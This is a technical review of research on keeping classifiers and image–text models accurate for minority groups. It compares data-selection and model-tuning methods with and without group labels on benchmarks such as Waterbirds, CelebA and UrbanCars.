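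The "difficult" policy keeps the examples with the highest scores, "easy" those with the lowest, and "median" those nearest the middle, while "stratified" samples from 50 bands across the score range. The researchers also drew random subsets and oracle subsets, balancing the latter across groups as far as the data allowed without repeating examples. They balanced classes the same way in every subset, including the random ones, so the gap between random and oracle measures what group labels add to class labels.

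Four of the ten datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a version of CivilComments with four groups instead of 16. Colored MNIST links each of the ten digits to a colour. MetaShift shows cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and NICO shows six kinds of object in settings such as grass or water. The three versions of UrbanCars show city and country cars pasted onto scenes. The shortcut is the background in UrbanCars-B, an object beside the car (such as a traffic light or a cow) in UrbanCars-C, and both in UrbanCars-A.

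Scores based on a trained network were better at finding minority examples. On UrbanCars-C, where minority examples make up 5% of the data, ranking images by the forgetting score gave an average precision of 13.8%, compared with 5.2% for SupProto and about 5% for a random ranking. Average precision is the share of minority examples among the images ranked so far, averaged over the positions where a minority example appears.

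A useful signal can also do harm if the policy points the wrong way. The researchers measured the strength of the shortcut in each coreset by its bias level:

bias level = the largest value, over all classes and attributes, of P(attribute | class) ÷ P(attribute)

A bias level of 1 means class and attribute are unrelated. In UrbanCars-C, a random 10% coreset had a bias level of 1.92. Choosing difficult examples by EL2N lowered it to 1.54, while choosing easy ones raised it to 2.0, the maximum for two equally common classes. At that level, at least one kind of object appeared only with its usual kind of car. SelfSup coresets stayed at 1.92 or 1.93 under every policy. Dharmasiri and colleagues therefore consider embedding scores less likely to worsen bias by accident, but these scores did not reduce bias on this dataset either.

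### What difficult examples recover at 40% of the data

The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 40% of each dataset, with EL2N as the difficulty score. The last column is the share of the oracle gain that the difficult examples recovered.

| Dataset | Random | Easy | Difficult | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.0 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 84.4 | 113% |
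| MetaShift | 73.8 | 58.6 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 30.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 65% |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 15.6 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 38% |
| UrbanCars-C | 52.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 21% |
| UrbanCars-A | 16.8 | 7.2 | 23.2 | 50.4 | 19% |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 79.0 | 38.3 | 71.1 | −169% |
| NICO | 44.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | no oracle gain |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 | no oracle gain |
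| CivilComments | 77.4 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 72.0 | no oracle gain |

Difficult examples beat random ones on six datasets, but the share of the oracle's gain they recovered ranged from 19% to 113%. Of the six, they did worst on UrbanCars-A, the only dataset with two shortcuts. Its smallest group has ten training images.

Some of these shares depend on very few test images. The MetaShift figures match 48 and 51 correct answers out of 65, so the "full" recovery there is a difference of three images. On UrbanCars-C, the gain from 52.0% to 54.0% matches five images out of 250. The tables have no error bars.

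Averaged over all ten datasets, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% for random subsets, 56.1% for difficult ones and 66.3% for the oracle. Always choosing difficult examples would have recovered 11% of the oracle's gain over random selection. The study also reports seven other combinations of score and policy at this size, using EL2N and SelfSup, and all of them averaged lower than random selection.

The average is much higher, at 63.8% or 78% of the oracle gain, if the best of the eight combinations is chosen for each dataset. This figure is optimistic because it picks the winners by their test results, but it shows how much depends on the choice. Stratified selection by EL2N was best on MultiNLI, while selecting easy examples by SelfSup was best on CivilComments. A developer would have needed group labels to find this out.

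Average accuracy can reveal some of the failures. Dharmasiri and colleagues single out coresets whose average accuracy is at least ten points below that of a random coreset. At 40%, four label-free results meet this condition, all with EL2N: difficult examples on MultiNLI, easy examples on CivilComments, and both median and easy examples on UrbanCars-C. None of the label-free results on CelebA meet it at that size.

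### Why easy examples won on CelebA

On CelebA, choosing a policy by average accuracy would have led to the wrong choice. Selecting difficult examples gave 94.9% accuracy on average but only 38.3% on the worst group, while selecting easy examples gave 88.0% on average and 79.0% on the worst group. A developer without group labels could not have measured this gap and would probably have chosen the model trained on difficult examples.

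The study's class balancing may explain this. Blond people make up about 15% of CelebA, less than the 20% needed to fill half of a 40% coreset. Balancing therefore puts every blond image, including those of men, into every such coreset, and the policies differ only in which non-blond images they keep. The difficult non-blond images probably show people with fair or light brown hair. A network trained on many of these labels fewer people blond, and accuracy falls most for blond men. The easy ones probably show people with clearly dark hair, so the network labels more people blond, which improves accuracy for blond men but lowers average accuracy.

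The CelebA oracle has the same limitation. It cannot add blond men, because every subset already includes all of them. It can only balance men and women among the non-blond images, where women already make up about 52%, so an oracle subset has almost the same mix as a random one. Group balance can hardly explain the oracle's 12-point lead at 40% of the data, and at 60% random selection leads instead, with 73.3% against 56.7% for the oracle. Variation between training runs probably explains much of both gaps, so the −169% in the table is weak evidence about the value of group labels.

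Easy examples did not reliably beat random selection either. Those chosen by EL2N scored 80.6% at 5% of the data, against 47.2% for random selection, but slightly less than random selection at 10% and 60%.

### Smaller and larger subsets

Group labels matter most when the subset is small. The next table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the ten datasets at each subset size. The last column uses the best of the eight label-free combinations for each dataset, a choice that again requires knowing the test results.

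| Share of data kept | Random | Difficult (EL2N) | Oracle | Best label-free choice per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.3 | 26.4 | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 38.3 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| 40% | 54.8 | 56.1 | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 58.8 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 61.9 |

At 5%, even a perfect choice of policy recovers only 49% of the oracle gain. At 60%, it slightly beats the oracle.

The oracle subset performs worse as it grows because the small groups run out of images. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% at 5% of the data and 83.3% at 40%. A 5% subset has about 240 images, so equal groups would need 60 waterbirds on land, and the dataset has 56. A random subset of that size with balanced classes would contain only about six. At 40%, the oracle subset has the same 56 waterbirds on land but about 900 on water, and a random subset already contains about 48 of the 56. Most of the oracle's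 remaining advantage comes from landbirds on water, because it keeps all 184 and a random subset keeps about 48. If the Waterbirds recovery at 40% is measured against the 5% oracle subset instead, it drops from 65% to 53%.

Difficult examples have the opposite problem, because a small subset of the hardest ones consists largely of mislabelled, unclear or atypical examples. On MetaShift at 5%, difficult examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.2% and an average of 33.0%. Guessing between cats and dogs would have scored 50%, so the network had learned some associations backwards. On Waterbirds, difficult examples did worse than random ones at 5% (31.9% against 44.7%) but much better at 10% (68.5% against 40.5%). Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several of the worst cases, but no single remedy worked everywhere. Median selection helped on Waterbirds at 5% but did worse than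 difficult selection at 10%.

Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest a rule that needs no group labels: choose difficult examples, and make the subset large enough that average accuracy at least matches that of a random subset. In their own tables, 40% subsets of difficult examples fail this check only on CivilComments and MultiNLI, if the 0.1-point shortfall on UrbanCars-B counts as a match. Using random subsets for those two datasets gives an average worst-group accuracy of 59.0%, or 36% of the oracle gain, even with the CelebA failure included. At 60%, difficult examples pass on nine of the ten datasets, but following the rule would lower average worst-group accuracy from 58.8% to 55.3%. On CivilComments, for example, average accuracy rises by two points while worst-group accuracy falls by 17.

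Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, offer a theoretical reason why small subsets hurt minorities. They prove that if a coreset aims only to represent the data as a whole, the extra error for group *j* is at least of the order of

σ<sub>j</sub>² × (*n* ÷ *n*<sub>j</sub>) ÷ *m*

where *m* is the size of the coreset, *n* the size of the dataset, *n*<sub>j</sub> the size of the group and σ<sub>j</sub>² a variance term for it. The formula is easiest to understand for a random coreset, which contains about *m* × *n*<sub>j</sub> ÷ *n* members of the group. The extra error is inversely proportional to that number, so a group that makes up 1% of the data needs a coreset ten times as large as one that makes up 10%.

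The paper's own method uses group labels to represent each group well. It raised worst-group accuracy on three sets of multilingual text tasks, using 10% of the data, by up to 14.2 points over random selection and up to 6.5 points over GradMatch, a label-free method that picks examples whose combined gradient resembles that of the full dataset. If both maxima come from the same task, GradMatch achieved about 54% of the group-label method's gain over random selection.

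*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) reports far higher worst-group accuracy than any of these with a label-free method, but the results don't appear to be comparable. In each pass through the data, the method takes more examples from classes with a high total loss and favours high-loss examples within each class. With 10% of the data in each pass, its reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.2%, compared with 90.3% for training on everything. However, the groups appear to be the classes themselves, waterbirds and landbirds, without regard to background. Measured by class, a CelebA model could misclassify every blond man and still score about 94% on blond people, because nearly all the others are women. The method may well help the worst class, but these figures don't measure how much of the oracle gain it recovers.

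### Whether the oracle is an upper limit

In Dharmasiri and colleagues' results, the oracle group-balanced subset scored below random selection at 40% on CivilComments, MultiNLI and NICO. They describe this subset as an upper bound because it uses information that the other methods lack, but these results do not support that description.

These three cases are not equally convincing. Every NICO score in the tables is a multiple of two, as it would be if the group had 50 test images, so the four-point gap probably comes from two images. On MultiNLI, the oracle was ahead at every other subset size. On CivilComments, it trailed random selection at 10%, 40% and 60% and led only at 5%, so balancing the groups is evidently not enough to guarantee a gain. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing helped on the same four-group version, but they also used group labels to tune and stop training,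 whereas the coreset study trained for a fixed number of steps.

The choice of examples within each group also matters, as an experiment on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C shows. The researchers built three kinds of coreset, each with the same number of examples from every group, by choosing random examples, the easiest or the most difficult. All three had the same bias level, but the coresets with the most difficult examples gave comparable or lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, at coreset sizes of 5% and above, a balanced coreset needs all 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the difference must come from the images chosen for the other groups.

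This finding raises a concern about methods that look for minority examples among a network's errors, or among predictions that change under blurring, because both tend to find the hardest members of a group. Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the images in their Waterbirds error set hardly mattered, but that may be because Just Train Twice keeps the rest of the training data, including the ordinary examples, while a coreset discards it. Difficult examples are probably more useful when they are added to typical ones than when they replace them.

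An oracle subset is therefore better understood as a strong, simple use of group labels than as the best possible one. A developer who knew the groups could do better than random balancing by also choosing which members of each group to include.

### Pruning the training data of a face generator

Fewer studies compare data selection with and without group labels for models that generate images. Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) did so in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, using CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits of which 67% show women. They trained a generator that turns random noise into a face step by step, using either all 28,000 training images or half of them.

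Their label-free method sorts the portraits into 24 clusters by their embeddings and keeps equal numbers from each, favouring the images nearest the cluster centres. The label-aware version keeps equal numbers of women and men. An automatic classifier then judged the perceived gender of 4,000 generated faces, and the researchers measured how far the results were from an even split:

divergence = sum over genders of (share generated) × log(share generated ÷ ½)

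The divergence was 0.044 with all the data, 0.016 with balanced clusters and 0.005 with balanced genders. Balanced clusters thus recovered 72% of the label-aware gain. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the imbalance, however, which flatters the label-free method. The three values correspond to about 65%, 59% and 55% women, and on that scale the recovery is about 60%. (Even an equal number of women and men in the training data did not produce an equal number of generated faces.)

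Gender balancing left image quality almost unchanged. Pruning by loss or gradient size, which resembles selection by difficulty, barely affected the gender balance, with divergences of 0.040 and 0.043.

Clustering also made the generated faces somewhat more balanced on other attributes, lowering the divergence by 5% for age, 20% for skin tone and 32% for hair colour. The researchers did not run label-aware versions for these attributes. Balancing several attributes at once with labels requires a separate group for each combination, so two genders, three age bands and four skin tones already make 24 groups. Clustering avoids this, but the developer cannot choose which differences it balances. When Briq and colleagues used only two clusters, the portraits split mainly by perceived gender, even though the method had no gender labels. In a more varied collection, the clusters might instead reflect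 visible differences unrelated to people.

Unlike worst-group accuracy, the test measures how often each kind of person appears. It does not measure whether the generator depicts them equally well or avoids stereotypes.

### Selecting data for image–text models

Models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions, and can then classify a new image by comparing it with short descriptions. Their training sets contain hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs from the web. Developers usually use another model to select from these pairs, without group labels.

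A common filter keeps the pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model scores as a good match. This resembles the "easy" policy in the coreset study. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined such a filter on DataComp CommonPool, a large public collection, after inferring which demographic groups the data depicted or mentioned. The filter removed data about some groups at higher rates and made existing under-representation worse. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes the same risk when a model repeatedly filters its own training data, since it tends to keep examples that fit what it has already learned. The paper's method mixes in other data to counter this. The paper also suggests filtering different subgroups at different levels, which would require knowing the subgroups.

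Removing near-duplicates also changes who appears in the data. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on the 375 million pairs still available from LAION-400M, a web collection, and on two versions cut by half. The standard method, SemDeDup, groups similar images and keeps the one in each group that lies furthest from the centre of its cluster. FairDeDup instead uses a list of 110 descriptions combining attributes such as age, gender and race. From each group of near-duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the description least represented among the images kept so far. This requires no labels for individual images, but someone has to decide which attributes belong on the list.

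The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models recognised one group than another in the same role, across 52 categories of people. Lower is better.

| Groups compared | Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Masculine and feminine | Largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
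| Lighter and darker skin | Largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and the average gap by skin tone, although overall performance barely changed. FairDeDup reversed part of the increase in the average gaps and made the largest gaps smaller than they were with the full data, but it widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. In a smaller test on labelled photographs, the share of people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The experiment had no version balanced with true labels, so it does not measure how much of an oracle gain the list of descriptions recovered.

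Other label-free curation appears to help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public image–text models on UrbanCars with both shortcuts present. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered. Worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) but a moderate one with training set size (0.41).

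The comparison by Sarridis and colleagues cannot establish their claim that curation alone explains the 25-point gap, because the models came from different developers and differed in design, and DFNDR-2B improves the data in other ways besides filtering. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars, so average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Comparing a curated dataset with unfiltered data also doesn't show how close it comes to one balanced by group.

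Group information does not solve the problem for these models either. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) inferred perceived gender and occupation from images and captions and balanced the training data accordingly. They trained more than 150 models and distinguished representation bias, a general tendency to favour one gender when an image gives no evidence of either, from association bias, a link between gender and particular occupations. Balancing reduced both, but they concluded that it was not enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

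Training on balanced data for only the last tenth of the run changed representation bias substantially, whereas association bias depended on how much of the whole run used balanced data. Even with balanced data, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and other images link machinery with men. An attempt to prevent this by also removing the link between gender and a long list of related objects reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

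None of these studies compares a label-free subset of image–text data with an equally large subset balanced by true group labels, as the coreset study did for classifiers. A lack of labels used to be an obstacle, but in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to mark more than 276 million boxes in the images and label people's perceived gender and race or ethnicity. With these labels, a linear formula based on how often things appear together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which makes the composition of the data a promising target for selection. Although the labels are inferred, researchers could use them to make the missing comparison.

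## Group labels used in tuning and in benchmark design

In the coreset study, only someone with group labels could have known which selection policy suited CelebA. Other supposedly label-free results can depend on group knowledge in the same way, even if the method itself uses no group labels. Researchers may use validation data with group labels to choose settings and stopping points, compare several methods by worst-group accuracy and recommend the best one, or design the method and the data around an attribute they already know to be a problem. A developer without that knowledge can't expect to reach the published accuracy.

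### The cost of tuning without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the group labels in the validation set contribute to worst-group accuracy. In their main comparison, they chose each method's settings and stopping point using worst-group validation accuracy. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

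| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
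| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Every method lost at least ten points. By comparison, labels in the training set added only 2.6 points when used for balancing and 4.3 when used for group DRO. The best result was 63.1% without any group labels and 80.5% with both sets labelled, a difference of 17.4 points. Labelling only the validation set gained 13.1 of those points. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter much more for choosing a model than for training it.

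The comparison is partly artificial, because a developer with group labels for the whole training set could set some of that data aside for validation and would never have to choose a group subsampling or group DRO model by average accuracy. The figures matter most for developers with no group labels, who in this experiment would have lost 13 to 24 points compared with the published results.

Liu and colleagues had already reported this problem when they introduced Just Train Twice. When they tuned the method for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Standard training did better on CelebA, at 47.2%, but they had tuned standard training with group labels. They found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise minority examples.

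Even the 54.4% in the table may overstate how well Just Train Twice performs. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tried only 40, 50 and 60 training passes for the first network, a range that Liu and colleagues had found with group labels. A developer with a new dataset would have to search a much wider range.

Some later methods depend less on validation labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) presents a form of worst-case training that beat earlier methods when the researchers tuned all of them for average accuracy. It still did worse than when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy.

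### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Like average accuracy, worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any class) can be measured without group labels. Yang and colleagues tried both in their benchmark. They recorded validation results throughout each training run, applied several rules for deciding when to stop, and compared the resulting worst-group test accuracy with that of an oracle that stopped where worst-group accuracy was best. The table shows how many points two of the rules lost relative to the oracle. The second column shows whether the researchers list class imbalance among the dataset's main problems.

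| Dataset | Class imbalance | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | No | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | No | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

These results are compatible with those of Idrissi and colleagues. Selecting by average accuracy lost 15.0 points here and 16.5 points on average across the seven methods in the earlier table. Idrissi and colleagues did not try worst-class accuracy, so their experiment measures the loss from replacing group labels with a poor rule, not the loss from having no group labels. The table here covers only stopping points, but Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose all the other settings. Averaged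 over all methods, doing so lost less than two points compared with having group labels in the validation set.

Worst-class accuracy works well for choosing between models when the worst group belongs to a rare class. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a model that predicts "not blond" for everyone is 85% accurate but misclassifies every blond person. Choosing by average accuracy therefore favours models that rarely predict "blond", while choosing by worst-class accuracy favours models that predict it more readily, which improves accuracy on blond men as well as blond women.

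The table supports this explanation. On the four datasets with class imbalance, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost an average of 2.2 points, while selecting by overall accuracy lost 20.8. On the other two, the losses were 1.2 and 3.5 points, so there was much less to gain from selecting by worst-class accuracy.

CelebA also shows a weakness of the rule. Worst-class accuracy can reveal that a model does poorly on a whole class, but it barely reflects accuracy on a small group within that class. CelebA's validation set has 3,056 blond people, of whom only 182 (6%) are men. Suppose that one model recognises 92% of blond women and 50% of blond men, while another recognises 88% of the women and 80% of the men. The first model scores 89.5% on the blond class and the second 87.5%. If blond is the worse class for both, the rule would select the first model, which is 30 points less accurate for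 blond men. In the benchmark, the loss on CelebA averaged 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 6.3, so some models lost far more.

Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when the classes are equally common. If 98% of each class fits a shortcut, a model that uses only the shortcut has a worst-class accuracy of 98% but zero accuracy on both minority groups.

Some researchers now use worst-class accuracy routinely. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests selection by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, and relies on worst-class accuracy where no group labels exist. However, Yang and colleagues needed group labels to show that this rule was better than the alternatives, so a developer who adopts it assumes that the new dataset resembles theirs.

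### Choosing among methods

The selection rule also affects which method appears best. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiment, Just Train Twice beat standard training by 0.6 points when tuned with validation group labels and trailed it by 3.5 points without them. A developer who chose Just Train Twice for its published results but had no group labels for tuning would have been better off with standard training.

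Tuning by worst-class accuracy doesn't restore Just Train Twice's advantage over standard training. Yang and colleagues compared methods on 12 datasets with no group labels in the training or validation set. Just Train Twice, which looks for minority examples among a model's errors, averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 59.9% for standard training and 64.3% for simple resampling by class. On CelebA, the figures were 48.3%, 57.6% and 74.1%, respectively.

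Many papers still use group labels to choose models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods in its comparison, including those designed to work without group information, rely on it to choose the final model. This makes the comparison fairer, but every score is higher than a developer without group labels should expect.

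*ProME* accurately describes its setting as one without "training-group labels", but the phrase is easy to misread because the method still uses group labels on validation data to fit, tune and choose the final model. A network that does badly on the worst group may do well once its last layer is replaced, and the researchers use group labels to find such networks. The paper's main comparison takes other methods' results from earlier papers, each with its own protocol.

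### Validation sets built with group labels

Group knowledge can also be built into the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. If it had the same mix as the training set, it would have about 14 waterbirds on land. Anyone who uses this validation set benefits from its balanced backgrounds, even without looking at group labels. The version of Colored MNIST in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also balances colours within each class for validation but not for training.

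The balance makes label-free selection look easier than it is. If a model's accuracy on waterbirds on land drops by 10 points, its accuracy on all waterbirds in the validation set drops by 5 points, which worst-class accuracy would probably detect. With the training mix, the drop would be only half a point. Average accuracy benefits too, because half of the validation images go against the spurious correlation. (Liu and colleagues still lost 24 points on Waterbirds by tuning for average accuracy. They probably weighted each group by its share of the training data, since the averages they report for the test set fit that weighting.)

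Methods that train on validation data gain even more. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced one such method, deep feature reweighting. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, the method could balance only the classes, but it still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, where no other method exceeded 77.5%. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set probably explain this lead. On CelebA, whose validation set contains few blond men, the method reached 73.7%, slightly less than resampling by class.

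The same caution applies to a more recent result from the optimal transport method, which normally takes its reference set of minority images from validation data with known groups. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.9% with validation group labels and 89.3% without them. This small drop may understate how much the method depends on group labels, because half of the validation images in each class come from the minority group. Even an unlabelled reference set therefore contains far more minority images than the training data.

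*Just Mix Once* (2022) reports a similar preliminary result on bird images. Its method, tuned by average accuracy, did only about 5% worse than Just Train Twice tuned by worst-group accuracy. If the researchers used the standard Waterbirds validation set without reweighting it, average accuracy was already a partly group-balanced measure.

The paper on deep feature reweighting points out that another method needs enough minority examples in the validation set, even though it does not necessarily need their group labels. This is because the method trains several classifiers and chooses the most reliable one by looking at the examples on which they disagree.

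### Tuning on inferred groups

Another option is to infer groups in the validation set and treat them as real. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, one that relies heavily on the shortcut. It sorts the validation examples by their true class *y* and by the class *b* that the biased classifier predicts. With *K* classes, this gives *K*² pseudo-groups, and the score for a candidate model is

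score = (1/*K*²) × sum over all pairs (*y*, *b*) of the model's accuracy on the examples with true class *y* and biased prediction *b*

If the biased classifier followed the background exactly on Waterbirds, the four pseudo-groups would be the four true groups, and the score would equal the average of the four group accuracies. The lowest pseudo-group accuracy could substitute for worst-group accuracy. But the two pseudo-groups in which *b* differs from *y* are the biased classifier's errors, so the score relies on the same assumption as Just Train Twice.

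*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and uses these pseudo-groups for tuning. This was effective in its experiments. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees also use pseudo-groups in place of validation group labels.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried tuning on inferred groups under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in the smallest group, and 200 validation images, with two in the smallest group. They inferred the groups with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which draws a heatmap of the image regions behind each prediction and then clusters the heatmaps. They used these groups to correct the models and to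 choose the corrected version with the highest accuracy averaged over the groups.

The clearest failure came on Follicles, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles. The model has to identify the growth stage but can use the follicle's size as a shortcut. Only 63% of the images that the clustering placed among the small growing follicles belonged there. Delzer and Bender examined the 20 versions with the highest validation scores for RR-ClArC, which penalises a model for responding to the shortcut. The version with the highest validation score also did best on the test set when the true groups were used, but validation scores based on inferred groups had no meaningful relationship to test results. Delzer and Bender say that choosing by those scores was basically the same as picking a model at random. The version chosen with inferred groups had an average group accuracy of 68.8%, compared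 with 79.8% when the true groups were known and 72.5% before any correction.

That result combines the effects of wrong labels in training and in validation, but a second experiment separates them. In a version of CelebA where the boldness of a watermark predicts whether the person is smiling, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% with true groups and 57.0% with inferred ones. But one of the 20 leading candidates trained with inferred groups did about as well as the best model trained with true groups. The researchers did not choose it because the validation labels were faulty.

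Worst-class accuracy would not have solved the problem, because in several of these datasets the classes were equally common and 98% of the images in each class fitted the shortcut. On one of these datasets, a standard model classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 1.8%.

True labels did not fully solve the problem either. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 99.7%. A large search over settings is therefore likely to find a model that was merely lucky. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had fewer settings to tune.

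### Knowing which attribute matters

Labelling even a small validation set by group requires someone to decide what the groups are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing about the spurious correlation beforehand, which may be difficult in practice. Researchers who use a benchmark already know which spurious correlation it contains.

Clustering does not remove the need for this knowledge. When Delzer and Bender looked for gender in CelebA, the clusters often reflected background colour. In tissue images from two hospitals, they looked for a difference in staining colour, but the clusters picked out a black bar covering part of some images. The researchers rejected these clusters because they knew which attribute they wanted. Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they outlined most clusters by hand after inspecting many visualisations. They doubt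 that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have got the same results. AUTO-D3M's result on MultiNLI has a similar weakness, because its developers chose the component that separated out negation words.

Knowledge of the groups can also come from a helper model. The most successful method in Delzer and Bender's study was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses no group labels itself and had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests. It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the correct class has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but the experiments used a second model trained on data with equal numbers from every group. The results therefore show how well the method works with a teacher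 that doesn't rely on the shortcut, and the researchers needed group labels to train that teacher.

A radiologist who suspects that a model relies on scanner marks can reasonably act on that suspicion, and doing so may take far less work than labelling thousands of images by group. But a method that depends on the suspicion being correct cannot protect a group that nobody has thought of.

### What a label-free result should disclose

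A reader can judge whether a result is label-free only if the paper states:

- **Use of group labels:** which data had them, and whether the researchers used them to fit the model, choose settings, decide when to stop or pick the final version.
- **Selection without labels:** the worst-group accuracy when a rule such as worst-class accuracy makes every choice, with standard training tuned by the same rule.
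- **Validation mix:** the size of each group in the validation set, and whether the proportions match those of the training data.
- **Origin of the settings:** whether default values and search ranges came from earlier experiments that used group labels.
- **Prior knowledge:** what the researchers knew about the relevant attribute, including any clusters they chose by inspection and any helper model they trained on balanced data.

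## Which disadvantaged groups can be found without labels

Any classifier that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on the group of examples it gets wrong. Retraining only replaces that group with another. No method can protect every possible group, so a label-free method has to assume something about which groups matter.

Setting a minimum size for groups helps only a little. If a model is wrong on a share *e* of all examples, the worst possible group contains as many of those errors as will fit, so

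lowest accuracy of any group with a share of at least *p* = 1 − *e*/*p*, or zero if *e* exceeds *p*

A model that is 97% accurate overall could be 70% accurate on a group that makes up 10% of the data, or wrong on every example in a group that makes up 3%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a model with 97% accuracy on that set could misclassify all of them.

Most of these groups don't matter to anyone, and images and class labels alone don't show which ones matter. Suppose two developers have the same bird photographs and class labels, but one worries about backgrounds and the other about birds in flight. A method that doesn't use group labels, run with the same settings, gives both developers the same subset, which may address only one of their concerns.

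Published methods rely on one or more of these assumptions:

- The group is large enough for the data to reveal it.
- The model learns the shortcut early, well before it learns the features that define the class.
- The model's errors fall on the group far more often than on everyone else.
- The model's internal representation places members of the group close together and apart from other examples.

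### A good subset that no selector can find

Small groups pose a problem that more computation cannot solve. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, proved that a training set can contain an excellent small subset that no selection rule can identify. Suppose a developer has *n* training examples and *v* validation examples, all with class labels, and may keep a share λ of the training set, where λ is less than a third. If *n* is large enough, then for every combination of selection rule and training method there is a classification problem on which

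expected error ≥ [λ(⅓ − λ)² ÷ 264] × [*n* ÷ (*n* + *v*)]

Yet a single training method brings the error close to zero on all these problems when given either the full training set or the best subset of the permitted size. The only difficulty is choosing the subset. A validation set as large as the training set only halves the bound, and removing the bound would take a validation set many times larger than the training set.

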